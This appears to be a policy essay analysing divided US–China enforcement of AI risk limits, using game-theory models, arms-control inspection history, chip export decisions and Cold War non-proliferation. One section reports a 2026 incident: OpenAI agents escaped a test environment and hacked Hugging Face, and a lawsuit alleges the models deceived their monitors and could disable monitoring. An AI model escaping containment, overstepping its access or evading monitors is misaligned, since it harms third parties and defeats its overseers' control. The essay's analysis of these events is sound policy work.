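A government that gives its rival a 40 per cent chance of performing would refuse the joint design and accept the divided one.

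The last two rows show how the saving can vanish. The trust needed depends only on the ratio of *L* to *B*, so the two designs need equal trust when their ratios are equal. The ratio is 1.5 in the joint design and one third in the divided design, but the divided design's ratio rises to 1.5 if its *L* goes up from 2 to 9. *L* could rise that much if the projects a government closes are valuable. Suppose Washington shuts down the imagined firm, and its staff and customers move to a similar company in China's bloc that Beijing leaves alone. The United States has then lost a useful developer to its rival and annoyed an ally, and the dangerous work continues.

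The ratio also rises to 1.5 if *B* falls to about 1.3, which can happen through gaps in enforcement without any bad faith. Even if both governments police their own blocs perfectly, developers may move to swing states, split their chips between blocs or start from an open-weight model that is already public. Each government then benefits very little, even from an honest partner. Smaller changes in both *B* and *L* can have the same effect, since a *B* of 3 and an *L* of 4.5 also give a threshold of 0.6.

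A design with a lower threshold is easier to join but not necessarily better. With the original numbers and the same *p* for both, joint enforcement has an expected value of 25*p* − 15 and divided enforcement 8*p* − 2. These are equal when *p* is 13/17, or about 0.76. Governments that trust each other more than this would do better to enforce jointly.

Joint enforcement also makes a government depend on its rival in more ways. Suppose it must trust the rival on intelligence, site visits, targets and force, and is 90 per cent confident that the rival will behave well on each. If these are independent, its confidence in all four is 0.9^4, or about 0.66, which is barely enough for it to take part. At 85 per cent for each, the result is 0.52 and the government stays out. The real drop is probably smaller, because a rival that is honest about site visits is more likely to be honest about the rest.

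The model treats performance as all or nothing, but a government might close nine of its ten projects and keep the one its army likes. The model also covers only one decision, but in practice a government that discovers cheating can leave the agreement. Its loss then depends on how long it takes to discover the cheating, which could be a long time under divided enforcement.

### Why inspection is expensive

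Much of the large loss in the joint design comes from inspection. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that states seldom limit their weapons because the access that would prove compliance can also expose military secrets. A state may therefore refuse inspectors even when it is complying.

They model a state that could arm in secret and a rival that watches it. In a "closed deal", the rival relies on its own spies and satellites. In an "open deal", the first state also cooperates with the monitoring, for example by admitting inspectors. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, a closed deal can hold if

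[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

The left side is the punishment a cheat should expect. *λ* is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within a given period, after which everyone knows about it, and *τ* is the chance that the rival detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. Together they give the chance that the cheating is exposed. *S* is the largest reward for compliance that the rival can offer and then withdraw. On the right side, *G* is how much better off the cheat is with the new weapon than under punishment, and *k* is the cost of trying.

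With invented values of 0.1 for *λ*, 10 for *S*, 50 for *G* and 1 for *k*, the rival needs to detect at least a third of unfinished efforts. If the prize *G* doubles to 100 and nothing else changes, it needs to detect 89 per cent. AI could be a hard case because a government that expects a strong model to give it a lasting lead sees a very large prize.

If spies and satellites can't verify compliance well enough, the two sides need a deal that allows inspections. Inspectors must see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that their government would rather exploit what they learned than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing except whether each side was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

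Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The organisation that hid the weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, so inspectors who investigated the concealment would also learn about his security. The Central Intelligence Agency had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American officials mostly took the obstruction as proof that Iraq had weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without this trade-off between proving disarmament and protecting the regime. That is a strong claim about a war with several causes, but there is good evidence that Saddam feared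 the inspectors as spies.

The great powers had more success between the world wars, when they limited large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers were enough to monitor compliance. They could not agree on limits for armies and air forces, which would have needed inspectors. The British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how far its stocks of war material had fallen.

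Inspection can also become safer. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept such inspections by the Soviets. In the second round of talks, its negotiators asked for access to only one production site. They proposed a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type without revealing technical details of other missiles. The two sides signed the treaty in 1987.

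These cases come from only three settings, although the arms races in them account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. They also concern states that limit their own weapons, whereas a third-party AI project belongs to someone else. An American inspector at a commercial data centre in one of China's minor partner countries might learn little that Beijing wants kept secret. The danger is greater where the owner also rents machines to an army or an intelligence service, which may be common because the same chips can serve both commercial and government customers.

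In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applied the argument to a possible US-China agreement to declare large training runs. To check that a run was below a threshold, a monitor might need to see the number of chips, how they connect, how busy they are and what they are computing. From this it could also learn how quickly the country can mobilise compute, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. Even a series of brief compliance reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if an analyst combined them with satellite images and job advertisements.

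Better technology doesn't necessarily solve this problem. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) explains that small satellites and AI can give a state information that helps it both check an agreement and gain a military advantage. Daley adds that a government has to worry about what its rival could infer from stored data with future AI systems. The government may respond by sharing less, which leaves its rival less certain of its compliance and gives opponents of the agreement a reason to demand more access.

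Daley's remedy is to design monitoring that shows whether a side is complying without revealing its other secrets, and that lets the inspected side check what information was released. A device like the missile sensor that reported only the size of a training run would make joint enforcement much less risky. If it cut the loss in the example from 15 to 5, joint enforcement would need trust of only about 0.33, and dividing the work would save very little trust. But Daley calls it conjecture that such a system would work against a hostile state.

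Divided enforcement avoids the problem by doing without shared inspections, which makes it a kind of closed deal. How well it works depends on what each side can see from outside. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with as few as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult. Chinese intelligence would therefore have a fair chance of finding the imagined 20,000-chip data centre. It would have much more trouble finding out whether the firm was training a forbidden model there or whether American officials had stopped it.

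### How trust can grow

Governments can raise trust, although the threshold treats it as a fixed number. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, studied how states that mistrust each other can use costly signals, which are actions a state with bad intentions would be less willing to take. He found that two trustworthy states can reassure each other if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

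In this kind of theory, trust is the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. The trust in the threshold is broader, because a government with bad intentions may still do its share if it fears the same project or expects to get caught shirking. Washington can distrust Beijing's intentions and still believe that Beijing would arrest a gang in Shenzhen that had a pathogen-design model.

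For the same reason, the arrest would tell Washington very little. Suppose American officials think there is a 30 per cent chance that China is trustworthy in Kydd's sense. They expect a trustworthy China to close a given project with probability 0.9 and an untrustworthy one to close it with probability 0.8, because the project threatens China too. If China closes it, the chance that China is trustworthy becomes

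(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.33,

which is hardly any change. Now suppose the project is a profitable company that also builds models for the Chinese armed forces, and that an untrustworthy China would close it with a probability of only 0.2. If China closes this one, the estimate rises to about 0.66. One expensive closure does more for trust than a long list of easy ones.

Divided enforcement could therefore be a first step for governments that are not ready to work together. It is easy to join because little is at stake, but for the same reason joining is a poor signal. The other side also has to find out about the signal. If China quietly closes the military supplier and sends a two-line notice, American officials may suspect that the company has simply moved to another building. A government that wants credit for an expensive closure may have to reveal more about it than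 the divided design requires.

### The case for acting without trust

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues that the two countries can make progress without trusting each other at all. Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would continue to develop AI and would reduce the risks for its own security, whatever the other did. They would also talk, but binding agreements would be welcome, not required.

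Sheehan calls trust between the superpowers "both unrealistic and unnecessary". The talks should instead give each side confidence that the other understands the technology, its risks and how to reduce them. The Americans shouldn't simply believe a Chinese official who says that his government takes a danger "very seriously", but after several detailed conversations they can usually tell whether the Chinese side has thought hard about it and worked on safeguards. That judgment, together with an analysis of China's interests, helps them predict what China will do.

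The talks could also make both countries' models safer. Sheehan suggests that they compare ways of testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade human control. Some of this knowledge could help a rival build stronger models, so he would share only techniques that improve safety far more than capability. A method that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable would probably be worth giving to an adversary. He would not loosen chip controls in return for Chinese safety measures, because he thinks a government that adopts such measures only as a concession will carry them out badly. In November, Treasury Secretary Bessent expressed a similar hope that the two sides would share good practice on testing.

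In terms of the threshold, Sheehan describes a case where *L* is zero or less. A government that benefits from its own safety work even when its rival does nothing can go ahead however little it trusts that rival. This is plausible for the measures he has in mind, which mostly concern each country's own models. An American laboratory that learns to detect dangerous abilities in its models makes Americans safer whether or not Chinese laboratories do the same.

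The argument applies to some policing of a bloc but not all of it. The United States would want to stop a criminal group in an allied country from building a tool for attacking hospitals, and it would not wait for a promise from China. It has less reason to close the imagined firm, which might be a promising company with a useful product and a slightly too large training run. Closing the firm would bring a definite loss, and much of the benefit would depend on whether China closed similar firms, so trust matters again for projects like this one. Trump's complaint that working with Xi on AI would hurt American companies is in effect a claim that *L* is large.

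Better understanding doesn't guarantee action either, as Sheehan accepts. A Chinese official could know exactly why a training run in a partner country was dangerous and still let it finish because the partner was important to Beijing. Sheehan presents his approach as a place to start, and concedes that, depending on how the technology develops, it "might well prove insufficient" and the two countries would then have to adapt quickly. If they did need binding limits on third parties, each would again have to ask whether the other would enforce them.

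### The trust that remains

Divided enforcement removes the need to trust a rival with access. Neither government has to trust the other to protect its sources, ignore the secrets in its data centres or use force with restraint on its allies' territory. This matters a great deal for two countries that spy on each other as much as the United States and China do, and it is the main reason to prefer the division.

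Each government still has to trust that the other is willing and competent to do work it cannot watch. Willingness is doubtful whenever a project is useful to the superpower that is supposed to close it. Even an honest government could wrongly approve a dangerous project, because nobody is clearly in charge of testing in either country. Sheehan's talks could help with competence but would do less about willingness, which Kydd's costly signals address. Outside inspection of a bloc could help with both, but it would bring back some of the problem of access.

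The two designs can also produce different levels of trust, so comparing their thresholds is not enough. Chinese officials might be 70 per cent confident that the Americans would close a run if Chinese inspectors were present, but only 20 per cent confident if nobody from China could check. They would then accept joint enforcement, which requires 60 per cent confidence in the example, and refuse divided enforcement, which requires only 25 per cent. Dividing the work makes cooperation easier only if it reduces the trust each side needs by more than it reduces the trust each side has.

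## Why each side may police its own bloc lightly

A government that shuts down a dangerous project in its own bloc also makes its rival safer, but it bears the whole burden itself. It also loses any advantage the project would have given it over the rival. Both superpowers therefore have a reason to be less strict than they promised, even when they agree about which projects are dangerous.

### When strict policing pays

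Suppose that one government polices its bloc strictly for a year. Each side gains safety worth *b*. The enforcer pays *c* in staff, lost business and annoyed allies. It also gives up *s*, an advantage that would have come at the rival's expense, such as a better model for its armed forces. The enforcer comes out ahead only if

*b* > *c* + *s*.

The rival gains *b* + *s*, because it is safer and avoids losing *s*. Adding the two results cancels *s* and leaves 2*b* − *c*, so the two sides together gain whenever 2*b* exceeds *c*.

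With invented values of *b* = 5 and *c* = 3, if the advantage is worth 4, strict policing leaves the enforcer with 5 − 3 − 4 = −2. It will therefore police lightly, although strict policing would make the two sides 7 better off in total. If the advantage is worth only 1, the enforcer gains 1 from strict policing and will do it without any promise from the rival.

When each side has an advantage of 4 to give up, a government's result depends on what both of them do:

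| | Rival is strict | Rival is lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Government is strict | 7 | −2 |
| Government is lenient | 9 | 0 |

Each government does better by policing its own bloc leniently, whatever the other does, yet each would be better off if both were strict than if both were lenient. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

More trust doesn't solve this problem, because a government that is certain of its rival's honesty still gains 2 by cheating. The earlier threshold concerned whether to join an agreement. Fear of discovery may restrain a government that is tempted to cheat. Suppose China would stop enforcing as soon as it learned that Washington was lenient. Over two years, honest policing is worth 14 to Washington. Leniency is worth 9 a year until China finds out and nothing afterwards, so Washington gains from it only if it stays hidden for more than 14/9 years, or about 19 months. Whether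 officials can hide it for that long depends on the form the leniency takes.

### Ways of being lenient

American officials could go easy on the imagined firm with 20,000 chips by not investigating it. They might never ask the cloud company who its large customers are, or they might leave that job to an office with four staff and other priorities. This would save much of the cost of enforcement and create no documents that could leak. To Chinese officials, it would look the same as incompetence, and incompetence may well be part of the cause.

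Either side could also investigate a firm in its own bloc and then not punish it. Officials might find that a training run is over the ceiling, warn the firm privately and accept its promise to be more careful. This kind of leniency is more likely to come out than a failure to investigate, because an investigation leaves files and witnesses.

Officials could instead exempt the firm, for example because it builds models for the armed forces. An exemption can be lawful and even public, and officials are most likely to grant one where *s* is largest.

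State projects are obvious candidates for exemption in both countries. *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026) cites a June TechCrunch report that the National Security Agency was preparing Anthropic's Mythos model for use in cyberattacks, and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. American security agencies also run the classified hacking test under Trump's June order, so they help judge the kind of tool they want to use. China's registration rules do not cover internal use.

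### American chip sales to China

The United States has relaxed its limits on chip sales to China several times since 2025. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes how the Trump administration halted exports of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits, in April 2025 and let them resume three months later. The reversal was part of a trade deal in which China eased its restrictions on rare earths, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox*.

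In December 2025 the administration cleared sales of the stronger H200 to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed such sales case by case instead of in effect presuming refusal. Sellers must show that the exports will not leave American customers short, that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers and that an independent American laboratory has tested the chips. China may not import more than half the number sold in the United States, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*.

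By May 2026 BIS had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, enough to fill 44 data centres of the imagined firm's size. This was about a quarter of the number sellers had requested. The buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. However, Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that some buyers joined the list only after BIS had cleared their licences. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals.

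Far fewer chips arrived. Beijing had told customs officers not to admit H200s and told Chinese firms to hold their orders. In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of AI chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). China let in the first H200s in August, case by case, and most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips in its third quarter, then stopped shipping them (Bloomberg, 2026, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*). If the US government took its full 25% share of that revenue, it earned $600 million in three months from relaxing its own rule.

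These sales are an imperfect test of light policing, because Washington was not leaving a dangerous project alone and the chips help its rival. In the model, *s* is negative here, because Washington keeps an advantage by holding chips back. It should have been easy to be strict, but the administration still allowed the sales, partly for revenue and rare earths. A limit on American or allied developers could be harder to keep, because relaxing it would bring in both money and an advantage over China. Some of the pressure was specific to chips, however, since China offered rare earths to get them but would be unlikely to offer Washington anything for leaving a dangerous European start-up alone.

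Congress, by contrast, pushed for tighter controls. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a bill that would let Congress block chip exports to adversaries (Axios, *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee*, 2026). Its chairman, Brian Mast, warned that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if it could buy Nvidia's chips freely (Nextgov, *Lawmakers worry over new rule*, 2026). In November, Mast used a power in export law to publish the normally confidential licensing records. On the same day, BIS's new rule on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect. The chairman of the House's China committee said the rule closed loopholes that China had been exploiting "for years" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

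Domestic critics can therefore make a government stricter, but these critics objected because leniency was helping China. Leniency that hurt China would probably have fewer opponents in Congress and could stay hidden for longer. The published tables were dated 11 May and marked the sales "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), so the public waited six months to see them. Chinese buyers at least knew about their own licences, whereas nobody in China would be notified of a decision to ignore a start-up in Japan.

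### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a supposedly isolated test environment and into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Nearly 700 agents took part. Because the victim was American, the federal government had its own reasons to respond firmly.

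The US government responded mildly to the July attack involving OpenAI's models. Two days after OpenAI disclosed it, the White House was monitoring the incident (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*). In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Later that month OpenAI joined the White House's voluntary accord, and in October the Super Intelligence Force began work on a system for reporting breaches. None of these steps included a penalty for the attack.

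State officials went further. In early August, fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack, including notes an agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public and is a "public nuisance" under state law because it knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He is asking a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. California also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that the company has strengthened its safeguards since July.

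The federal government appears to be investigating without punishing, but the obstacle may be the law rather than a lack of will. Under the main federal hacking statute, prosecutors have to prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and no one at OpenAI told the agents to break in. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, who once led the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said he would not look to that statute as it stands. Another lawyer, Elimu Kajunju, thought that only the first company to suffer such an incident could plausibly say it hadn't known. If Kajunju is right, the excuse gets weaker with each new attack. Congress could also change the law, and if it hears of several more break-ins and does nothing, lack of will becomes the better explanation.

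In the model, one possible reason California was stricter is that a state attorney general has little responsibility for keeping the American lead over China, which benefits the whole country, so *s* counts for less in Sacramento than in Washington. Another is party politics, since Bonta is a Democrat. In either case, a state lawsuit can't replace federal enforcement across a bloc, because California has no leverage over a cloud company in Japan. But a rival can read Bonta's complaint, which alleges that OpenAI's models tried to deceive the systems monitoring them and cites the company's own finding that agents it used internally could switch monitoring off. A Chinese province would find it very hard to bring a case like this against a company that Beijing wanted to protect.

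A government can also be lenient by leaving enforcement to the companies. The expected agenda for the September talks included a proposal that laboratories in both countries police themselves and share data on threats. Shared data would help, but a company has even less reason to be strict than its government does. The company bears the loss of sales and of its lead over competitors, while most of the people its model could harm have no connection to it.

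### American models behind Chinese proxies

OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, so many Chinese developers use relay services, which pass their requests to foreign models. MacCarthy wrote in July 2026 that Chinese authorities had "implicitly tolerated" the use of American models through overseas proxies. Two large companies, Ant Group and ByteDance, had reportedly reached Anthropic's Claude through overseas entities and cloud services instead (Chang 2026, *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*).

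The tolerance makes sense in the model. Chinese developers got better coding tools than they had at home, and some may have used the tools' answers to train competing models, a technique called distillation. Chinese officials could get these benefits by policing lightly, while the American companies bore the loss.

Chinese officials became stricter in the summer, when they saw a danger to China. On 8 June the Ministry of State Security warned that some relay services stored users' data without proper encryption and could leak or sell it, as Jiang (2026) reported in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*. The ministry said some operators were legitimate and advised developers to choose authorised platforms. Officials later told Chinese users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing flaws that would allow American surveillance, according to MacCarthy. Both measures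 were meant to protect Chinese data, not to enforce Anthropic's rules or stop Chinese users from misusing a powerful model.

*80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports that relay servers were still in wide use in September. Officials may not have been trying very hard to block them, or relays may be difficult to block. The customs order on H200s shows how firmly Beijing can act when it wants Chinese firms to stop using an American product, but chips are much easier to stop at a border than encrypted messages.

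China never promised to enforce American companies' terms of use, so it broke no agreement. The episode is better evidence of what Chinese officials do without such a promise. They left the practice alone while it mostly harmed Americans, and acted once they thought it threatened China.

### Reasons to be strict without a bargain

The same episode supports the main reply to the light-policing argument, which is that governments have their own reasons to restrain firms that could harm them or escape their control. China regulated recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI before it had any AI bargain with the United States. The Australian Institute of International Affairs explains this as an effort to balance economic growth with social stability. A party that fears unrest gets a large *b* from controlling what chatbots write, whatever Washington does. Sheehan's "AI safety in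 parallel" relies on similar self-interest.

Both governments also have security reasons to restrict their own companies' models. Chinese leaders fear that the United States could use China's strongest models to attack Chinese networks, and MacCarthy says this is partly why Beijing is moving towards closing those models. The United States also restrained a leading American company without a promise from China when it barred foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5. But *s* was probably negative again, because the order was meant to keep a powerful model away from adversaries. It is weak evidence of how Washington would treat a model that only Americans and their allies could use.

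The reply works best for dangers that strike at home. So far the model has assumed that strict policing protects both sides equally. Suppose instead that the same total benefit of 10 can fall unevenly, with *c* still at 3:

| Whom strict policing protects | Benefit at home | Benefit to rival | Enforcer's result if *s* = 4 | Enforcer's result if *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides equally | 5 | 5 | −2 | 1 |
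| Mostly the enforcer | 9 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Mostly the rival | 1 | 9 | −6 | −3 |

The two sides together gain 7 in every row. The enforcer is strict when the danger is mostly at home, even if that means giving up a large advantage, and lenient when the danger is mostly abroad, even if strictness would give up only a small one. In the last row it would be lenient even with no advantage at stake, because the benefit of 1 is less than the cost of 3.

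A criminal group that attacks hospitals in its own country belongs in the second row, and either government would probably shut it down without being asked. For Beijing, a model that could help people organise against the Communist Party belongs there too. A model that helps make a contagious pathogen threatens both sides, because an outbreak is unlikely to stop at a border. Building one may offer little lawful profit or military advantage, so *s* should usually be small. Strict policing is plausible here too, if officials can recognise the danger.

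Espionage and attacks on the rival's networks belong in the last row. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that it had caught a group, which it suspected of links to the Chinese state, using Claude to automate a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. If Beijing sponsored the campaign, it had no reason to stop it, and an enforcement agreement that relied on Chinese police would have been useless. The NSA's reported plans for Mythos give Beijing similar grounds to doubt American policing. Officials on each side would also have little reason to pursue a private firm in their bloc that sold hacking tools for use only against the other bloc.

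Losing control of a very capable model is the hardest case to classify. The harm could reach everyone, including the government that let the project continue, but such a project might also promise a greater advantage over the rival than any other. Officials would have to weigh a likely advantage against a disaster they may think improbable. If a disaster would do a government 100 units of harm and strict policing would prevent it, then *b* is 100 times the probability of the disaster. If *c* + *s* is 7, a government that estimates the probability at 10 per cent will be strict, and one that estimates it at 5 per cent will be lenient. Both estimates could be sincere, and neither government has settled which of its agencies should make them.

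Projects in allied countries are harder to police than projects at home. Much of the danger may fall on the ally or third parties rather than the superpower, and *c* now includes any loss of the ally's goodwill, which the superpower may not want to risk while its rival offers looser terms. Washington and Moscow both faced this problem during the Cold War, when some of their allies wanted nuclear weapons.

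## How the superpowers restrained their own allies' nuclear programmes

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each tried to keep most of its own allies from building nuclear weapons. They did this without sending joint teams into laboratories, which makes it the closest large-scale test of divided enforcement. The test is imperfect because the two rivals also drafted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) together. The treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, allows five states to keep nuclear weapons and commits all other members not to build any. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that those members don't divert civilian nuclear material into bombs. AI has no equivalent of the treaty or the inspectors.

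### Why two rivals wanted the same thing

At first, both superpowers spread nuclear technology to client states and sometimes even helped allies develop weapons, as the political scientist Nicholas Miller describes in a review for Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues (2015), *Forum, No. 8*. The superpowers made the compromises needed to finish the NPT only after China shocked them by testing a bomb in 1964.

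Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, attribute the change to each superpower's experience with its own allies. France had become harder for Washington to manage as it acquired the bomb, and China harder for Moscow, so both superpowers became more willing to make sacrifices to prevent further proliferation.

In this theory, most governments would rather go without the bomb than live in a world full of nuclear states, and they comply as long as they expect others to. A few want the bomb whatever others do. The superpowers have to coerce these few, because each new nuclear state gives its neighbours a reason to reconsider. Coercion takes a lot of resources, so the superpowers can sustain it only if most states comply willingly. Suppose that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons is worth 30 a year to each superpower, and that coercing one stubborn state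 takes resources worth 3 a year. One superpower acting alone could justify coercing ten states. Two that shared the work could justify coercing twenty, but not sixty.

Collusion also protected each superpower from exploitation by the other. Without it, if Washington had threatened to abandon an ally that wanted a bomb, Moscow could have offered that ally protection, or let its own allies arm while Washington restrained the American ones. Coe and Vaynman found that neither superpower tried to give states seeking nuclear weapons "assistance, reassurance, or any support" (quoted by a reviewer in Maddux and Macdonald 2017, *Article Review Forum 68*). To divide AI enforcement, each side would similarly have to promise not to offer visas and chips to engineers whose firm the other has closed.

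To test the theory, Coe and Vaynman compiled data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the NPT or broke it. The reactions fitted the theory's predictions, and Coe and Vaynman conclude that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, an effect earlier studies had not found. They also document direct collusion, which the superpowers arranged in private and sometimes disguised. This is stronger evidence of coordination than the similar reactions, since each superpower had its own reasons to fear new nuclear states.

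One episode looks much like the bare warning in the example of the Chinese intelligence officer. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told Washington that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. American intelligence confirmed it. Western governments, which had far more influence in Pretoria than Moscow did, pressed South Africa to stop, and it did not carry out the test.

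### One treaty, private deals and exclusion

The superpowers used different methods for different countries. In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, Verdier (2008) built a model to explain which countries the superpowers would win over with the treaty alone, which they would bribe or threaten individually, and which they would leave out and punish.

Each country in the model has one local rival. A country that has the bomb when its rival doesn't gains *z* at the rival's expense, and building the bomb costs *c*. If both build it, neither gains anything and each has paid *c*. When *z* is larger than *c*, this is the same prisoner's dilemma that tempts the superpowers to police lightly. The nuclear powers can change the result by offering a reward *a* for giving up the bomb and threatening a sanction *d* for refusing. A country will accept if

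*a* ≥ *z* − *c* − *d*.

It could still accept the reward and cheat. If *q* is the chance that a cheat escapes notice and *s* is the punishment for one who doesn't, the country will comply only if

*a* + *s* ≥ (*z* − *c*) / (1 − *q*).

With invented values of 10 for *z*, 4 for *c* and 2 for *d*, the reward must be at least 4. The threatened punishment must be at least 8 if half of all cheats escape, and at least 20 if three quarters do.

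A treaty offers every member the same terms, so the nuclear powers have to pay all of them what the most reluctant one demands. In private deals they can pay each country only its own price, but they have to negotiate every deal separately. Suppose that ten countries demand rewards of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and that each agreement costs 3 to negotiate, whether it is a treaty or a private deal:

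| Method | Rewards | Negotiation | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One treaty for all ten | 100 | 3 | 103 |
| Ten private deals | 55 | 30 | 85 |
| Treaty for the four cheapest, private deals for six | 61 | 21 | 82 |

The mixture is cheapest. If the nuclear powers value each country's restraint at 12, they should also leave out the country with the most expensive deal, because it would cost them 13.

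Real countries fall roughly into these groups. Mexico, Peru and Senegal did not want a bomb and ratified the NPT quickly. The middle group includes NATO members, most of Eastern Europe, South Korea and Taiwan, which gave up the option because a superpower protected or threatened them. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed.

Verdier tested the theory on 157 countries, 151 of which ratified the treaty. He estimated how various conditions changed the chance that a country that had not yet ratified would do so in a given year. A long-running rivalry with another state lowered the chance by 41 per cent, and a superpower's promise of defence raised it by 71 per cent. A large increase in American aid raised it by only 4 per cent. Richer and more populous countries, which could more easily afford a bomb, were slower to ratify.

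Latin America was an exception. Membership of the Rio Pact, the defence treaty between the United States and Latin American countries, lowered the chance of ratifying in a given year by 57 per cent. This more than cancelled the effect of a defence promise and left those countries about a quarter less likely to ratify than countries with no promise. Verdier can only suggest that the United States has a love-hate relationship with its traditional zone of influence. The result is awkward for any plan that assumes a superpower has the most influence close to home.

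Ratification also slowed when the exporters of nuclear technology quarrelled. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to control their sales, but the group then did not meet for thirteen years. Between 1977 and 1991, the yearly chance of ratification was about half what it was before and after. The quarrel was mostly within the American bloc. The United States, Canada and Australia dominated the supply of uranium, while France, West Germany and others were willing to sell plants that could make material for bombs. According to Gavin and colleagues, Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, had complained during the group's founding talks that the Western European allies were "most troublesome", and contrasted them with the Soviet Union.

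Countries can ratify a treaty and still break it, and Verdier lists Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea as members that cheated. The superpowers may also have promised to defend countries that were already inclined to cooperate, which would make the promises look more effective than they were. The model's most important limitation for divided enforcement is that it treats the nuclear powers as a single player. It explains how a patron could manage its clients, but not why either patron would trust the other to do so.

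### American allies who wanted the bomb

For seven decades the United States has offered to defend its allies if they renounce nuclear weapons. *Friendly Proliferation* (Chevreuil, 2026) calls this arrangement a central pillar of how the United States manages its alliances. In *Atomic Assurance*, Lanoszka (2018) doubts that it worked as well as many scholars think. He argues that an alliance can often prevent an ally from becoming interested in the bomb, but is much worse at stopping a programme that has begun.

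In Lanoszka's explanation, an ally can't be sure that its patron would risk nuclear war to defend it, and large forces stationed on its territory are the best evidence that it would. If the patron suddenly announces that those forces are leaving, the ally may start work on a bomb. Threatening to end the alliance then makes the ally's original fear worse. If the ally depends on the patron economically or technologically, Lanoszka thinks the patron does better to use that dependence as leverage.

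West Germany began considering nuclear weapons after press reports in July 1956 that the United States planned large troop cuts. It soon joined a short-lived project with France and Italy to develop them. For the next decade it avoided clear promises, and American officials struggled to turn their economic power into agreements. It signed the NPT in 1969 and completed ratification in 1975. Lanoszka credits this outcome more to West German domestic politics than to American pressure. Similarly, Australia gave up its programme after the Labor Party, which favoured disarmament and had other uses for the money, came to power.

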